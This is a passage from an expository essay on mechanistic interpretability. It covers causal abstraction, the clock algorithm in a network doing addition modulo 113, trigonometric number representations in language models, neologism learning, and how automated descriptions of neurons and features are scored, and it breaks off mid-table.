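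To test an entire algorithm, a researcher has to match several of its steps with parts of the network at once. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, the condition is:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *ω* translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equality means that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it. If this holds for all the interventions that *ω* translates, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

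Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether they show the same relation. Two circles and two stars do, because both pairs match, and so do a circle with a square and a star with a diamond, because both pairs differ. An obvious algorithm checks each pair in turn and compares the results. Geiger and colleagues build a tiny network by hand that follows this algorithm. One hidden unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first, with negative results set to zero. The two units have equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first check.

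Suppose both pairs match, so the correct answer is yes. An experimenter replaces the values of these two units with their values from a run in which the first pair differed. In the algorithm, the first check now gives "different" and the second still gives "same", so the answer should change to no. The network has to answer no as well, and it has to match the algorithm for every other combination.

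In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned the same task. The experimenters could not match the algorithm to sets of neurons, but they found a match when they rotated the coordinates used to describe the activations and so looked along directions, as researchers do with features. Researchers disagree about how much freedom they should have in choosing such translations. If that freedom is reasonably limited, causal abstraction gives the operational view a definite standard, defined only in terms of values and interventions.

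### A network that adds on a clock

The fullest account of this kind is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studies a network trained to do addition modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It is a transformer, like large language models, but has only one layer, with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

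Nanda and colleagues examined the weights of a network that had learned to add without being told how. They found that it turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer by how close that answer's angle is to the total.

An ordinary clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so subtracting 12 doesn't take a separate step.

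The network does not store angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of the clock hand's tip. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry, where *w* is the angle that corresponds to one unit:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock, the cosines are about −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are about −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The tip of the hand is therefore at (0, 1), which is 90 degrees, as it should be.

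The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The cosine of an angle falls from 1 at 0 degrees to −1 at 180, so the score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. In the example, 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network can compute the score easily because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed for each answer and can serve as weights. The score is then a weighted sum of two numbers that the network has already computed.

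A single clock with 113 positions would not separate neighbouring answers well. They would be only about 3 degrees apart, so a wrong answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network instead uses five faster clocks, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far per unit as the single clock's hand. All five give the correct answer their highest score, but their scores for the other answers differ. If the five count equally, the correct answer gets a total of 5, while its immediate neighbours get about −2.

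In this account, the network's important features are ten quantities, the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) on each of the five clocks. Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the neurons' activations for each one. Along each direction, the formula accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation across all pairs of inputs. A single clock accounted for most of the behaviour of 433 of the 512 neurons.

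Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by changing the network and measuring the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct answers. When they replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3% and the network answered as accurately as before. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been mostly noise. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss. Removing just those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

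These tests are mostly ablations and replacements, not the systematic swaps that causal abstraction requires. But they do test whether the quantities in the account are both necessary and sufficient. Removing them makes the network fail, while removing everything else slightly improves its performance.

The account also explained why a network that has memorised its training data can suddenly begin to generalise long afterwards, which had puzzled researchers. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how much of the clock method was present at each stage of training. It grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network still failed on unseen pairs. The network then lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy on those pairs jumped. They could track this only because they knew which quantities to measure, which they could not have learned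 from a label such as "modular addition".

Networks that learn this task don't all use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks trained with different settings learned different circuits, and that networks of a simpler design used many more frequencies than transformers did. "Adds two numbers modulo 113" correctly describes all of these networks, so it can't distinguish between them, but their equations can. The clock method has also turned up in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that does modular addition on pictures, also by combining periodic features using trigonometric identities.

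### Addition in language models

Nanda and colleagues chose a tiny network and a task with an exact answer, and they warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in three mid-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. These models had learned arithmetic only as a by-product of learning to predict text. The models had to add two numbers between 0 and 99.

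Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent each number by its position along a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this a generalised helix, because a circle stretched out along a line is a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 37 is at 252 degrees, because 7 is seven tenths of a full turn, and 25 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, the position for numbers that end in 2. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 37 and 25 are at 133.2 and 90 degrees, which add up to 223.2 degrees, the position for 62.

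To test whether GPT-J uses this geometry, they used a variant of the interchange intervention. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the activation for the right one. At the layer where this worked best, it raised the score of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the helix's approximation of that activation, a combination of nine quantities calculated from the number, raised the score by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the activations with the same number of components raised it by 6.13, even though it could use whatever patterns varied most. A short mathematical description therefore captured most of the information about the number that the model used.

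They also worked out roughly where each step happens in GPT-J. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, brings the helices for the two numbers to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

This account is less complete than the one for the small network. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the most important neurons' inputs with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. They could not isolate how the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated this step either. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary when the model had to divide, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation, so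 GPT-J probably represents something else about numbers as well. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may use several methods at once. People who hold the operational view can treat these as gaps for further experiments to fill, but for models of this size the account remains unfinished even for two-digit addition.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Nobody thinks that downloading a model is a way of understanding it. But if it were enough to say what a network does, a list of its weights would seem to be a perfect explanation, since anyone who has the list can run the network and answer all of Woodward's questions about its behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat this gap between having a network and understanding it as what is peculiar about the field. Physicists have to discover the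 laws that particles follow, whereas interpretability researchers know every number and operation in a network from the start and still do not understand the whole.

Proponents of this view answer that an explanation has to compress what it explains. The positions of a swinging pendulum fill a long table, but an equation and the pendulum's starting position are enough to reproduce them. The equation can replace the table because the positions have structure. Random noise has no structure, so nobody can shorten it or understand it.

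The difference is large for the adding network, which has roughly 226,000 weights, while the account by Nanda and colleagues consists of the trigonometric formulas, the five frequencies and a few coefficients. Someone who has this account can also see consequences without calculating. For example, the scores depend on *a* and *b* only through their sum, so raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 should leave the scores nearly unchanged. De Regt expects an intelligible theory to allow this kind of qualitative prediction, which would be very hard to make from the weights.

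Besides being short, an explanation has to be in a form that people can use. A zip file is much shorter than the document it contains, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, reading it does not help anyone understand the document. An explanation also has to be faithful to the network's intermediate steps. "Add the numbers, divide by 113 and keep the remainder" is shorter than the clock account and gives the correct answer every time, but the network contains no such division. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that only matches a network's outputs from one whose steps match the activations at each layer.

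The compression requirement changes the operational view, because two correct accounts of what a feature does can now differ in whether they explain it. Modular multiplication is an example. Researchers analysed networks that had learned it, using the waves that had worked for addition, and found every frequency present at once. They concluded that the networks' method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the problem to the choice of waves. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a clock.

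The trick, as with logarithms and slide rules, is to turn multiplication into addition. Suppose the multiplication is modulo 7. The first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. These are all the numbers from 1 to 6, so each number can be replaced by its place in the sequence. The numbers 2 and 6 are in second and third place, so multiplying them means adding 2 and 3 to get 5. The number in fifth place is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The places wrap around after six steps, so a network can add them on a clock with six positions.

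The earlier description of the multiplying network, with all its frequencies, was accurate but explained little. A change of mathematical coordinates turned it into the later description, which is also purely operational, and no feature needed a label. This counts against the assumption, sometimes made by opponents of the operational view, that putting an unreadable specification into words is the only way to make it understandable.

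But compression also gives a reason to use words. A formula that specified the weekday feature without relying on what readers already know about the days would be far longer than "days of the week". The shortest usable account of a feature that closely follows a familiar concept is likely to be a phrase, perhaps with a list of exceptions, while for the features of the adding network it is an equation. Some features may have no short account of either kind. Even in the small adding network, 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit a single clock closely. The "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who named it, present it as a conjecture.

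### What the symbols stand for

A second objection is that an equation still needs words to say what its symbols stand for. To use the score formula for the adding network, a reader has to know that *a* and *b* are the inputs and that *c* is a possible answer.

One explanation of the symbols can serve for every feature, as with the numbering of features in a dictionary. Lewis's method defines new terms using terms that people already understand, which in a network can be the terms for its inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that once the inputs and outputs have a meaning, the causal role of an internal state can settle what that state represents. In the task with two pairs of objects, suppose the second pair is two faces. The result of the second check varies with whether the faces match, and the rest of the algorithm uses it to reach an answer. The result can also be wrong. If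 an experimenter sets it to "different" while both faces are smiling, the final answer will be wrong too. Geiger and colleagues conclude from this that the state represents whether the two faces have the same expression. A person can put that into words, but the words follow from the causal role and add nothing to it.

The adding network shows how much depends on what the inputs mean. It receives 113 arbitrary symbols, none of which is inherently a 7. If someone doubled the number attached to every symbol, again keeping only the remainder after division by 113, every correct sum would still be correct. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 would become 6 + 8 = 14. The pattern of sums alone therefore does not determine which symbol stands for 1. This is a case of the double fit that Lewis wanted theories to avoid. The experimenters avoid it by stating which number each symbol stands for, which they need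 to do only once for the whole network. For a language model, much of this labeling is unnecessary because the inputs and outputs are already pieces of ordinary text.

Verbal descriptions have a similar problem. Before Huang and colleagues could test whether "years between 2000 and 2003" described a neuron, they had to decide whether the phrase included 2000 and 2003. They say natural-language explanations often need explanations of their own, and they would rather use something like a programming language.

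Anyone can retell the adding network's clock method in plain English, so the network does not prove that an explanation can avoid words altogether. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells it using rotations around a clock face and a comparison to sliding one ruler along another. Many readers will find this easier to follow than the identities, and it may be why they feel they understand the network. But the retelling describes only the method as a whole. One of the network's ten main features, the sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) on the clock with frequency 42, has no name apart from its formula. A reader who knew only the retelling could not calculate that feature's value or predict which frequencies the network would fail without.

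Lewis's answer works best when a feature is only a few steps from the inputs or outputs. Deep inside a large model, a feature may depend mainly on other unnamed features, which may depend on still others. A description of its role that mentioned only input and output text could become too long for anyone to follow. Similarly, the detective could have told the whole story without the letters X, Y and Z, but it would have been harder to keep track of who did what.

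## The view that people and models need new words

Lewis's detective made up the names X, Y and Z because nobody yet knew who the culprits were. In *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend a similar step for AI systems. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so each has some concepts that the other lacks. They expect a closer look to reveal differences even in concepts that the two seem to share, such as positive sentiment or high-quality code. If so, a familiar English word for a machine's concept will mislead people. They propose new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

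They assume this premise more than they argue for it, though they mention that chess grandmasters have learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero. Most of their argument is about what words are useful for.

### What new words would add

A useful word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be used often. People have no word for the exact placement of the chairs around a particular table because they would rarely use it. "Thing" applies to everything but conveys almost no information. Hewitt and colleagues compare a complete account of a network's mechanism to a word for the chairs' placement, and tests based only on a network's outputs to "thing". Successful new words would fall in between, as "doomscroll" does.

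Words also combine with other words. Suppose researchers had a word for what a model treats as a good answer, and learned that the model's standard matches the human one except that it favors longer answers. They could then ask for answers that are good in the model's sense, but short. They could not easily do this with an equation for a feature's strength.

New words might also make researchers less likely to read human concepts into a network. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests the network has the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would remind people that the neuron probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A number such as "feature 157" also avoids suggesting a human concept, but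 a language model given that number in a prompt can't identify the feature from it.

### Whether the old words are enough

One objection is that people can explain anything a network does in existing words, if necessary at length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it could be long and cumbersome. People who had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one would communicate badly, and they could not form words like "houseboat".

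This concession makes their argument weaker than their title. They show that new words save effort, but not that understanding is impossible without them. Barez and colleagues cite them for the stronger idea that some of a network's computations may be impossible to describe faithfully in natural language. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that effectively can't be translated into human ones. The case for new words doesn't depend on whether such concepts exist. For example, the Dutch word "gezelligheid" is useful even though an English speaker can explain it as a sense of warmth and cosiness in company.

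Other critics expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, and that people cannot reason about why. They also expect superhuman systems to widen the gap. Neither reply is conclusive. Sensitivity to a meaningless word may be a fault in the model that does not reflect any concept. Superhuman performance also does not always require new concepts, since a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person, using a method that people designed.

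Hewitt and colleagues also object to the goal of mapping all of a network's circuits. They doubt that anyone could do this for a large model, and they point out that neuroscientists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* without thereby understanding it. These objections count against a bare list of parts, but not against an account as short as the clock method for modular addition.

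### Teaching a model a new word

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In neologism learning, researchers add a token for a new word and adjust its embedding until the word has the effect they want. They freeze everything else in the model, so it behaves exactly as before on any prompt that does not contain the word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model. They taught it a new word for each of seven concepts, one of which was answering in a single sentence. For each concept, they took 700 questions and had a stronger model write three suitable answers to each. They added "Give me a ___ answer" to every question, with the new word in the blank. They also paired each suitable answer with an answer Gemma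 would normally give, as an example of what the word does not mean. The embedding for the single-sentence word started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", which has nothing to do with length.

Training adjusts the embedding to make the suitable answers more probable. Let *r*(*y*) be the increase in the log probability of an answer *y* relative to the original model. The training procedure minimises:

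$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_c) - r(y_r)\,]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big)$$

Here *y_c* is the suitable answer, *y_r* is the usual one, *β* is a positive constant, and *σ* is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term shrinks as the suitable answer gains more probability than the usual one. The second term shrinks as the suitable answer itself becomes more likely, so the procedure cannot succeed only by making the usual answer less likely.

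To measure success, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed on 100 new questions:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. With the new word, answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

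### Asking the model what the word means

The training examples show what a new word does but never describe it. Even so, when Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what a new word meant, it could often say something accurate. They call this self-verbalisation. For example, Gemma said that the word for wrong answers stood for responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says that researchers do not know under what conditions models can do this.

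A model can also make up a plausible meaning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured how much of the gap this closed, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They tried single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested, as well as long descriptions. For the long descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turn the answers into an instruction. The table gives the share of the gap that each closed. Figures above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

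| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
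| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, while a single English word did much worse. This fits Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's claim that existing words can express a new concept but only at length.

However, the 127% for wrong answers shows a limit of the test. The training examples for that word were factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, while the long description included instructions to add misspellings and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. A random string is a wrong answer, so the description could score well while describing a different behaviour. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description produces the measured effect, but not that it means the same thing as the word.

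Some of the synonyms also seem to come from the words whose embeddings Hewitt and colleagues started from. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap, so the 36% for "exact" is probably weak evidence of what the new word had come to mean. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

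### A synonym that only works for machines

The most striking synonym, "lack", came from an early, informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's answer also incorrectly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". According to Hewitt's blog post, the researchers first considered the answer a failure because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

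They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma mostly listed ingredients: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the same kind of effect on a model as the neologism but that people see as unrelated to it.

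The result has plausible explanations. A "lack answer" could suggest an answer with parts missing, and both models come from Google, so similar training data may explain why the word affects both. Other words in the same experiment also had large effects. Asking for a "text" answer reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, although asking for a "record" answer left it at 42.8.

Even so, "lack" shows that a verbal description can be right about a model's behaviour and still explain nothing to a human reader. It is an English word and it passes a causal test, but a person who read it as a concept's label would not guess that the concept was brevity. Tests that feed descriptions back to models cannot detect this problem, so researchers would also have to test whether people can make predictions from the descriptions.

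### How well new words combine

A trained word is an operational characterisation that can be used in a sentence. The training examples define it, and measurements of behaviour show whether it works. Evidence is mixed on whether it can also be combined with other words.

Hewitt and colleagues found that requests for two concepts at once, such as a single-sentence and flattering answer, closed 52% of the gap when they trained each word with only one form of request, and 76% when they varied the wording in training. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on another model, Mistral 7B, one for short answers and one for answers suitable for children. The word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of its gap alone but only 23% when combined with the other word.

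Combination seems to work better when the training examples already involve it. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) taught models new skills, each through a set of 20 new tokens, using training examples that combined each new skill with familiar ones. In one task, the skills were operations on strings of digits, such as shifting the digits to the right. After learning two skills separately, the models could use both in one problem, more accurately than a model that had only seen examples of each in its prompt.

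Berthon and colleagues also found evidence that a word can help a model more than its definition, but only after the model has learned to use the word. They gave several models three examples of the logical operation XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ. Adding the name "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy considerably more than adding a description of the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the name nor a description helped. "XNOR" is about 15 times rarer than "XOR" in recent text, so the models had probably seen too little of it to associate the name with the skill.

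### Concepts that already had names

The seven concepts do not really test the central claim, because people chose them and could already express them. Hewitt and colleagues created the training examples with plain English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible". Park and colleagues compared their new words with the instructions behind them. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For children's answers, the new word closed 69% and the instruction closed 86%.

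Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, got a similar result when they trained a word on definitions of a concept instead of examples. The concept was hallucination, language models' tendency to state falsehoods fluently. When they asked a model 1,000 questions, 28.7% of its responses were hallucinations. This fell to 21.9% when they told it not to generate the new word's concept, and to 19.1% when they used the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead. In both cases the model mainly declined to answer more often, and it also gave fewer correct answers.

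Two experiments come closer to naming a machine's own concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had a Gemma model answer questions several times and score its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good tiramisu recipe, the model gave an effusive one, and when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the model's lowest-scoring answers, so this result shows something about its standards, but people can report that finding in ordinary English. The effect was also modest, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2.

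In the other experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. No everyday English word covers this. Gemma succeeded in 67% of cases with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in its prompt instead. This is better evidence that a trained word can convey something hard to convey otherwise, although the researchers still defined the concept themselves and could state it in a sentence.

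*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports a learned token that combines two requests, like "and". Its embedding is almost unrelated to that of any existing word, but its function is easy to state. A learned word can therefore be far from English in a model's embedding space without naming a concept that people would struggle to understand.

### From new words to features

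A trained embedding is an input to a network, not a feature that the network computes. The new word for flattery may act on some feature inside Gemma, but Hewitt and colleagues did not look for one. Researchers could name a feature with their method by steering a model with the feature and training a word on the resulting answers. The word would stand for the feature's effects on the output, but not the inputs that activate it.

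Other researchers have started from features and treated them as if they were words. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, asked a model what the word "X" means, but replaced the model's activation at "X" with the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature. The model then wrote a definition of the feature. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) improves on this kind of method by training a small adapter that rescales an internal vector and adds a fixed offset before the vector is inserted into the model's input.

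In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the later layers of a model to describe features from their directions alone. On 1,000 features held out of training, the model's descriptions agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. But Meng and colleagues had selected features with specific, well-supported labels, which left out the features that English describes badly and for which people would most need new words. All three methods, like automated labelling, produce descriptions in existing vocabulary.

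### Names and understanding

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim admit that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate the difference with the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a stick in Paris, whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to without giving the term's meaning. They use the example to criticise machine-written descriptions of activations, but it applies equally to new words. Training examples can determine which behaviour a new word refers to, but someone who uses the word may still not know what the examples have in common or how the network produces the behaviour.

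The new word is also less useful to people than to the model, which gets an embedding it can use immediately. A person sees only an unfamiliar string of letters and has to learn its meaning by studying examples, trying the word out or reading a description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect this to work only for concepts just beyond what the person already understands. A chess champion may be ready for a concept that would mean nothing to a beginner, so whether a new word helps to explain a feature depends partly on who is trying to learn it.

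## How much of a feature's behaviour short descriptions capture

The case for new words is strongest where existing words fail to describe a feature. To measure how often this happens, researchers score machine-written phrases by how well the phrases predict features' behaviour. Many phrases score badly, and some that score well are wrong. Finding out why a phrase fails is harder. English may have no short way to describe the feature, the model that wrote the phrase may have overlooked something, or the feature may have no clear pattern.

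### Writing and scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They applied it to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and other researchers later applied it to sparse autoencoder features. For each neuron, the much larger model GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron and wrote a short phrase to fit them. Atkinson and Feucht report in *Automated Interpretability* (2024) that these were the 20 most activating passages out of 50,000. Given only the phrase and some text, GPT-4 then predicted how active the neuron would be on each token.

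The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here *a_t* is the real activation on token *t*, *s_t* is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Suppose the weekday feature's activations on the six tokens "Court sits Tuesday and next Fri" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. Given the description "the word Tuesday", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The score is 0.88, although the description misses one of the two tokens on which the feature is active.

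Bills and colleagues also devised a causal test. They replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they relied mostly on the correlation.

Paulo and colleagues added to their labelling software some tests that take less compute. In one, detection, a language model uses only a feature's description to sort passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not. The score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing would score 50% when half the passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the task is to tell whether they are the ones that activate the feature. They compared the scores with people's ratings of how well descriptions fitted passages. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

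All these scores concern what activates a feature. The intervention score concerns what the feature causes. A model writes some text normally and some while the experimenters alter the feature, and a second model estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(d \mid \text{altered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(d \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

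Here *d* is the description, *p* is the probability the second model assigns to it, and 𝔼 is an average over many prompts. If amplifying feature 157 makes the text mention good names and public standing, the description "reputation" becomes more probable and *S* is positive. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention on almost any feature can produce a fixed output that is trivial to describe.

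### High scores for wrong descriptions

OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put that number at about 1,700 and tested a random 300 of them to see how far a high score could be trusted.

They used another model to list words and phrases that fit each description, and placed these in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fit its description (precision), and the description covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active (recall). For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it was also active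 in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among the 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores did no better than the others.

A simple case shows how a wrong description can score perfectly. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as active on the years 2000 and 2001. The score comes from ten passages, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", about which the description is right. The error comes to light only if "2001" turns up in one of the random five. If a proportion *p* of all passages contain it, the chance of that is:

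$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of noticing the mistake is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues would have made half of their test strings "2001", and the precision would have been 0.50.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it predicts every activation, and simulation scores favour such descriptions. The example depends on passages chosen at random, which seldom fall near the boundary between text that activates the feature and text that does not. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead looked for non-activating sentences that closely resemble the activating ones. They also found that automatically written descriptions tend to be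 too broad.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons with a given description help the model use the concept it names. They applied interchange interventions to groups of neurons in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. Groups chosen by GPT-4's descriptions mostly had no more effect than random groups, though neurons described in terms of numbers were an exception. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words had a much larger effect in every task. A plain table of activations was therefore more useful than the descriptions for choosing where to intervene.

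This result is about single neurons in an old model, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer, whatever its description. The descriptions were also not meant to cover the neurons' effects. As OpenAI acknowledged, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. The flaw in the scoring, however, arises for any feature when the test passages are mostly easy cases.

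### Replacing the encoder with descriptions

If descriptions captured everything about when features are active, a language model could use the descriptions to replace the encoder. It would read a passage, predict how strongly each feature is active and pass those values to the decoder. EleutherAI tried this with Gemma 2 9b and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active on any one token.

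A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8b, received a passage and a description and predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. It recognised about 40% of the active features and correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones. Across the whole dictionary of 131,000 features, wrongly calling 10% of the inactive features active would produce about 13,000 false alarms, against 20 correct detections out of 50 active features. Only about one in 650 of the features that the model called active would be active. The table shows how the false alarms would fall if the model ruled out inactive features more accurately but still recognised 40% of the active ones.

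| Inactive features correctly ruled out | False alarms | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 13,000 | 20 |
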